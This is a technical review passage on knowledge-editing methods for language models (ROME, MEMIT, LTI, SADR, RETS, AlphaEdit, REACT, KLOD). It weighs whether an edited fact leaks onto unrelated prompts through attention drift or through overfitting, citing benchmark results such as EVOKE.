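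Needed attention is the smallest increase in the attention weight on the subject that still lets the model produce the new object on the edited prompt and its rewordings. It may be zero for some facts, if the new content is strong enough to produce the new object at the old attention weights. Excess attention is any further increase on those prompts, plus any increase that promotes the new object on prompts the edit shouldn't affect.

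Edits succeed almost as often with SADR, which suggests that ordinary edits attract more attention than they need. This doesn't show that they need no extra attention, because SADR still lets each head's attention rise to a ceiling. SADR also makes the new object less probable on reworded prompts, so some of the attention it removes was probably useful there. In the gradient-blocking experiment on GPT-2 XL, one of the models in the mask study, about half of the edits succeeded without any pressure on the search to raise attention, so at least for those facts, the edit doesn't have to work by raising attention.

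The attention an edit needs may be hard to separate from the excess in practice. If a head has similar queries for location and colour, the attention that makes a location edit succeed will also appear on the colour question, where none of it is needed.

The most direct experiment would restore the original attention weights in the edited model while it processes the edited prompt and its rewordings. Wang and colleagues did this for the two specificity tasks but do not report doing it for these prompts. If the new object disappeared here too, the edit would depend on the drift. If the new object remained while specificity failures decreased, much of the drift would be unnecessary for the edit.

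A graded version would measure how much is needed. In each later head, one would mix the original weights with those after the edit:

$$\alpha(t) = (1-t)\,\alpha_{\text{original}} + t\,\alpha_{\text{edited}}$$

The mixed weights still add up to 1. The heads attend as they did before the edit at $t = 0$ and as they do after it at $t = 1$, with the edited content in place throughout. In the earlier example, a head's weight on "Tower" rises from 0.25 to 0.71, and the content there adds 6 points at full weight. If "New York" needs 3 points from this head to win, a weight of 0.5 is enough. The weight reaches 0.5 at a $t$ of about 0.54, so nearly half of the rise is excess.

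A complementary test would separately patch the attention weights and the content they carry. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for evidence placed in a prompt, though not for edited models. In one setting, the match with the full effect was 0.35 when only the attention weights were patched and 0.88 when only the content was. These scores add up to more than 1, and the paper warns against treating them as shares of a whole. In an edited model, combining the pre-edit content with the post-edit attention weights would show whether extra attention alone can suppress "Paris", as the hijacking account seems to require.

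The graded test has to cover the edited prompt, its rewordings and both specificity tasks for the same edits. The key result is how much leakage remains at the smallest $t$ where the edit still works. If little remains, a better penalty than SADR could remove most of the failure. If a lot remains, no limit on attention weights will fix the failure without weakening the edit, and the content at the subject has to change.

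## Do other explanations and fixes account for the same failure?

Overfitting could also explain the leak, without reference to attention. All the editing methods that Zhang and colleagues examined reward the model for giving one answer to one prompt. If training only requires "New York" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the model can meet that requirement with a cruder rule, such as giving "New York" whenever the tower appears. Zhang and colleagues call the result Editing Overfit. They define it as a raised probability of the new object on questions that contain the edited subject or relation, explicitly or by implication, when the correct answer is unrelated to that object.

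They first saw it on multi-hop questions, which require the model to reason from the new fact. After an edit that made Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model answered "Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?" with "Steve Jobs". On such questions, the average probability GPT-J gives the new object rises from 0.27% before editing to 41.03% after a ROME edit. The probability of the correct answer also rises, from 5.20% to 17.96%, so the model can make some use of the new fact, but it usually gives the new object a higher probability than the correct answer.

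"Overfitting" is a slightly odd name for this, because it normally means that a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. ROME-edited GPT-J prefers the new object on 99% of reworded prompts, so the edit does generalise, but too far.

Zhang and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting. Making many edits at once with MEMIT changed little, since each fact still had only its own prompt. Adding five reworded versions of that prompt made MEMIT worse on every task except paraphrases. Adding five true facts about the same subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters, improved results on all the tests of overfitting. So the edit lacks examples in which the same subject has a different answer, rather than examples in general. This fits the earlier point that ROME's objective contains no prompts about the tower's colour or height. GPT-4o wrote the extra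 facts to resemble the test questions about other attributes, which may inflate the gain on that task, but the other tasks improved too.

### The EVOKE benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built EVOKE to measure this kind of overfitting. Most of its tasks correspond to tests from earlier sections, but the names are easy to confuse.

| Name in EVOKE | Name used here | Example after the Eiffel Tower edit |
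|---|---|---|
| Subject Specificity | Relation task | The color of Eiffel Tower is |
| Prefix Distraction | Distract Neighborhood task | Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre is located in |
| Relation Specificity | ordinary neighbourhood test | The Louvre is located in |
| Multi-hop Reasoning | closest to the reasoning score | The currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is |

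EVOKE's "Relation Specificity" is therefore not the Relation task. The main score for these four tasks is the usual percentage of prompts on which the correct answer is more probable than the new object. Zhang and colleagues also report the average probability of each answer.

The benchmark contains 1,489 false edits. *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two separate sets, with 458 edits for Subject Specificity and 1,031 for everything else. Different results on Subject Specificity and Prefix Distraction may therefore partly reflect differences in the facts edited.

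On GPT-J, ROME raises the new object's average probability from 0.63% to 54.15% on EVOKE's Subject Specificity prompts and from 4.60% to 26.13% on its Prefix Distraction prompts. Wang and colleagues measured 48.4% and 24.9% after ROME edits on their own two tasks. The scores are also close, at 6.77 and 32.57 on EVOKE and 11.94 and 30.42 on theirs. Both groups are explaining the same failure, whichever explanation is right.

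The failure persists in newer models. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran EVOKE on several of them in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* and report how often the new object beats the correct answer, so a lower rate is better.

| | Subject Specificity: no edit / ROME / MEMIT (%) | Prefix Distraction: no edit / ROME / MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 / 57 / 73 | 31 / 45 / 72 |
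| Mistral 7B | 2 / 51 / 70 | 30 / 37 / 53 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 / 67 / 75 | 36 / 43 / 46 |

After ROME edits, all three models fail on most questions about the edited subject's other attributes, but they lose much less accuracy when the subject appears only in the preceding sentence. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast in the older Llama models.

Ye and colleagues also asked the edited models the multi-hop questions in ordinary chat, instead of scoring the next token. Another language model graded how well each reply used the new fact, from 0 to 100. ROME-edited Qwen3.5 averaged 65.8, compared with 6.4 before editing. In about four-fifths of its correct replies, the model wrote out the intermediate step. Part of the multi-hop failure thus depends on requiring an immediate answer. Writing out steps may not help with the question about the tower's colour, which has no intermediate step,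 and Ye and colleagues didn't test such questions in chat.

### Learn the Inference

Zhang and colleagues' own fix, Learn the Inference (LTI), takes its example from the unedited model. If a prompt begins "Imagine that Eiffel Tower is located in New York", the unedited model can use that statement when it completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in". LTI tries to make the edited model process the bare prompt as the unedited model processes the prompt with the statement in front. When added to ROME, it replaces the objective in the search for the target vector with a weighted sum of three terms:

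$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{subject}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

**The subject constraint** penalises the difference between the edited model's vector at the subject's last token and the vector the unedited model produces there after processing the statement. Both vectors come from a later layer than the edit, which is layer 15 in GPT-J.

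**The output constraint** does the same for next-token probabilities, using the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. ROME's objective rewards raising the probability of "New York" all the way to 100%, whereas this term penalizes further increases once "New York" is more probable than the statement alone would make it.

**The new-knowledge constraint** is ROME's usual term, which rewards the new object.

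None of the three contains an attention weight, whereas SADR limits those weights directly. LTI's subject constraint does limit an input to them, because it acts on the vector from which later heads compute their keys and values for "Tower". Zhang and colleagues chose the layer with this in mind, relying on earlier evidence that attention from the final token to the subject in layers 15 to 20 of GPT-J is closely related to the answer.

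The example that LTI imitates differs from an edit in where the model can get the new answer. When the prompt states that the tower is in New York, an attention head can copy "New York" from that statement, so the vector at the second "Tower" doesn't need to contain it. The edited model has no statement to copy from, so it might be unable to give the new answer if its subject vector matched the example's exactly. The subject constraint and the new-knowledge constraint therefore probably conflict.

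In the ablation, ROME with LTI performed about as badly as ordinary ROME when the output constraint was removed. When the subject constraint was removed instead, LTI still improved on ordinary ROME, but less than with all three terms. The subject constraint, which is the part of LTI closest to attention, therefore achieves little without the output constraint. Changing the layer at which the subject constraint applies also made little difference.

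The table gives the scores before editing, after editing, and after editing with LTI, and the share of the lost score that LTI recovers.

| | Subject Specificity | Regained | Prefix Distraction | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 85.59 → 21.83 → 30.79 | 14% | 54.58 → 15.22 → 28.17 | 33% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 85.59 → 25.98 → 38.21 | 21% | 54.58 → 20.55 → 26.02 | 16% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 80.35 → 6.77 → 28.38 | 29% | 64.81 → 32.57 → 49.73 | 53% |
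| GPT-J, MEMIT | 80.35 → 17.69 → 29.91 | 20% | 64.81 → 39.32 → 48.56 | 36% |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 97.38 → 45.63 → 57.42 | 23% | 58.44 → 46.66 → 53.13 | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 97.38 → 23.36 → 47.60 | 33% | 58.44 → 25.36 → 36.81 | 35% |

For ROME on GPT-J, SADR regains 23% and 60% on the corresponding tasks, and both methods lower paraphrase scores by about 3 points. A fix that doesn't involve attention weights thus works about as well as one that penalises them, though the data differ, so these results can't show which method is better.

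Like SADR, LTI tends to recover less on questions about the subject's other attributes, probably because both apply their constraints only on the edit prompt.

The Subject Specificity score doesn't show that LTI is better at suppressing the new object than at restoring the correct answer. With ROME on GPT-J, LTI lowers the new object's average probability on these prompts from 54.15% to 10.18%, undoing 82% of the increase caused by the edit. The correct answer's probability rises only from 1.80% to 3.52%, about half its value in the unedited model, so the new object is still more probable than the correct answer on most prompts.

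### Is the search simply too aggressive?

Ye and colleagues found that changing MEMIT's learning rate and number of steps can work better than adding LTI. MEMIT and most of its successors search for the target vector with a learning rate of 0.5, a setting inherited from ROME, and shrink the vector if it grows beyond a fixed limit. In Llama 3.1 8B, this left the edited subject's vectors much longer than normal ones, even after the shrinking. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 and raising the number of steps from 25 to 100 brought them back to a normal length. With only these changes, MEMIT did better than MEMIT with LTI on edit success and on all four tests of overfitting.

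This is a problem for any elaborate fix, including SADR. When Wang and colleagues compared SADR with weaker versions of ROME, they tried no learning rate below 0.05. But Ye and colleagues' comparison leaves out paraphrases, where gentler edits usually lose the most. No one has compared SADR with a slow search on the same edits with paraphrases included, so it's unclear how much of SADR's advantage would remain.

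The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the length of the edited vector only weakly predicts which edits leak, though it seems to. A correlation across edits can only detect the effect of something that varies between them. If nearly all the vectors are too long, and the limit holds many of them at a similar length, excessive length could contribute to every failure without predicting which edits leak.

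Excessive length could even cause the failure by changing attention. A very large edit determines most of the vector's direction at "Tower" after the rescaling that precedes each attention layer, and that direction determines the keys and values of later heads. Ye and colleagues report no attention weights, but measuring drift after a slow search would be an easy way to test this.

### The position of the edit affects what leaks

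Overfitting to one prompt doesn't by itself explain which part of the prompt will trigger the new answer. ROME, MEND and ordinary fine-tuning all learn from the same kind of prompt and answer, but their effects on EVOKE's Relation Specificity score differ. On GPT-J, fine-tuning lowers the score from 84.28 to 9.74 and MEND lowers it to 53.09, so models edited with these methods often give the new object when the question repeats the relation but names another subject. ROME lowers the score only to 79.64. Its errors appear when the prompt names the edited subject, probably because ROME stores the new fact under a key computed at the subject.

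Moving the edit to a different token gives a more direct test. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu and colleagues) proposes RETS, which edits an MLP at the last token of the relation, at the end of the prompt. In GPT-J, the edit is in layer 18 of 28. By that layer, attention has brought information about the subject to the final token, so the MLP's key there can reflect both the subject and the question. The edit doesn't change the vector at "Tower", so the keys and values that later attention heads compute from that token don't change either.

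Liu and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J. Their "R-Specificity" corresponds to the Relation task.

| | Other attributes of the subject | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100.0 | 15.3 | 83.7 | 621.7 |
| ROME | 48.5 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 620.5 |
| RETS | 83.3 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 542.4 |
| RETS without subject constraint | 90.7 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 618.1 |

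Liu and colleagues took the unedited model's own top predictions as the correct answers, so that model scores 100 by construction. This choice probably also explains why ROME scores so much higher here than on the other benchmarks, since the edit has to displace answers the model already ranked highest.

RETS regains about two-thirds of what ROME loses on the subject's other attributes, but it loses 25 points on paraphrases and makes the text more repetitive. The last row shows that the edit also affects other subjects. An edit at the end of the prompt depends heavily on the relation, so without further protection it also changes where the model says the Louvre is. Liu and colleagues limit this by adding keys from prompts about other subjects to those that the update should preserve.

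These results are consistent with attention drift, because with RETS there is no edited subject for later attention heads to over-attend to. They are equally consistent with the view that altered content at the subject causes the specificity failure.

One of their examples suggests that content plays a role. After an edit changing Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, ROME-edited GPT-2 XL named Shanghai Shenhua as his club, while the model edited with RETS still answered FC Barcelona. If the ROME-edited model had learned to answer "Chinese" whenever Messi came up, it would have done so here, but it named a Chinese club. The usual comparison between "FC Barcelona" and "Chinese" could miss this kind of error.

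### One failure at two levels

Ye and colleagues make a more general version of the overfitting argument. The edit prompt determines only what the model should do on that prompt, so countless versions of the model fit the edit equally well but behave differently on other prompts. One has learned a new location for the tower, while another outputs "New York" whenever the tower is mentioned. Which version the edit produces depends on everything else about the method, including the layer it changes and the learning rate.

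Overfitting describes the rule that the edited model follows and why the training signal allows it, while attention drift describes part of how the model carries out that rule. Wang and colleagues' shortcut hypothesis already combines the two, since it attributes the drift to what the training objective leaves unconstrained.

Attention drift and overfitting still explain different results. Fine-tuned models give the new object even on prompts that never mention the edited subject, which extra attention to that subject can't cause. Overfitting doesn't predict Wang and colleagues' finding that restoring the original attention weights removes most of the new object's probability on the specificity tasks, because it would be equally consistent with a failure carried by the content attended to rather than by the attention weights.

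Measuring attention drift in models edited with LTI would help show whether LTI works through attention. If LTI reduces drift about as much as it reduces the leak, it may work partly that way. If the leak shrinks while the attention weights on "Tower" stay high, LTI must be changing the content instead. Testing LTI and SADR together would also help, because the combination should do little better than either fix alone if both remove the same part of the failure.

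### Why protecting other facts doesn't stop the leak

AlphaEdit, as Ananth K S and Hariharan describe it, collects the MLP keys of facts to preserve in a matrix $K_0$ and builds a projection $P$ that removes every direction those keys use. Writing keys as columns, $PK_0 = 0$. The edit then takes the form $\hat W = W + \Delta P$, which gives

$$\hat W K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta P K_0 = WK_0$$

The layer's output for the preserved keys doesn't change, however large $\Delta$ is. In practice, AlphaEdit treats directions that the keys barely use as unused, so the protection is approximate.

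The edit still has to change the output for the edited subject's key $k^*$. AlphaEdit chooses $\Delta$ so that $\hat W k^*$ comes close to the target vector $v^*$, as in MEMIT. Suppose keys had only two dimensions, with the Louvre's key at $(1, 0)$ and the tower's at $(0.6, 0.8)$. $P$ deletes the first coordinate to protect the Louvre. The tower's key still has 0.8 in the second coordinate, so an update can produce $v^*$ exactly without changing the Louvre's output.

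On a question about the tower's colour, the key at "Tower" is still almost identical to $k^*$, so the layer outputs $v^*$ again. Adding the tower's key to $K_0$ would make $Pk^*$ zero, and the edit would do nothing. A matrix can't give two different outputs for the same key, so restricting the update alone can't keep the new location while restoring the old output for questions about colour. Either the target vector has to change, or the edit has to move to a position where the key depends on the question.

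The projection doesn't directly address Distract Neighborhood prompts either. It can protect the Louvre's key, but the edited sentence at the start of the prompt still activates the tower's key and puts $v^*$ where later heads can attend to it.

The reproduction by Ananth K S and Hariharan measures specificity only on subjects other than the edited one. Even on those, after 2,000 edits, GPT-J's score fell from 83.41 to 75.70 and Llama 3 8B's from 89.48 to 68.96. A small test in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* includes the edited subject. Across 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, both ROME and AlphaEdit preserved other facts about that subject less well than facts about unrelated subjects, as we would expect from the argument about keys.

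That paper's method, DiKE, uses a network trained in advance to separate the edited fact from the subject's other facts, given the vectors of the subject and the relation. The search changes only the part that belongs to the edited fact, and the weight update includes a term that holds the rest steady. This directly addresses the content at the subject, provided the network can separate the two parts cleanly.

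### Switching the edit off, or limiting its output

REACT avoids the problem of the shared key by leaving the model's weights unchanged. It computes a direction that represents the change from the old fact to the new one, using 512 pairs of sentences that differ in which of the two objects they name. When the model runs, a separately trained classifier predicts whether the edit applies to the prompt. REACT shifts the model's internal vectors along that direction only if the classifier predicts that it does.

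On EVOKE with Llama 3.1 8B, REACT scores 98.15 on Subject Specificity, compared with 21.40 for MEMIT, and 74.32 on Prefix Distraction, compared with 25.97 for MEMIT. Zhong and colleagues give no scores for the unedited model, but it passed about 98% of the Subject Specificity prompts in Ye and colleagues' tests, so REACT seems to avoid nearly all failures of this kind. A model edited with REACT also prefers the new object on 82% of reworded prompts, although that figure comes from a different dataset.

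The probabilities look less perfect. On Subject Specificity prompts, REACT gives the correct answer an average probability of only 30.02%, compared with 56.14% for GRACE, which also leaves the original weights unchanged. GRACE's edits hardly ever take effect on reworded prompts, so its behaviour here is probably closer to the unedited model's. If the classifier had kept REACT's edits off on these prompts, the correct answer should have had its usual probability. Zhong and colleagues describe the lower figure as cautious calibration, but it could equally mean that REACT sometimes applies edits where it shouldn't.

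Other methods change the fine-tuning objective. OVERTONE, from 2025, smooths the training target for each token so that training pushes the model less towards extreme confidence. KLOD (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) stops rewarding the new object once its probability reaches a threshold, 85% in the main experiments. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other possible answers and in the model's predictions for the words of the edit prompt.

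After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, KLOD preserved 44.75% of the model's predictions on unrelated prompts, compared with 1.83% for OVERTONE and 1.87% for fine-tuning with the standard objective. On paraphrases, KLOD scored 47.37, below OVERTONE's 58.12. The threshold alone raised preservation only to 2.02%, so nearly all the gain came from the two penalties. LTI's output constraint both discourages excessive confidence in the new object and keeps the other probabilities close to a reference. KLOD's results suggest that the second function could matter more in LTI, although they come from thousands of joint fine-tuning edits rather than single ROME edits.

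Jeong and colleagues measure preservation on prompts unrelated to the edit, so we can't tell from their results whether KLOD or OVERTONE reduces the leak onto the edited subject's other attributes. KLOD's penalties apply only to the text of the edit. They can keep "Paris" ahead of "London" as the runner-up for the tower's location, but they aren't applied to questions about its colour.
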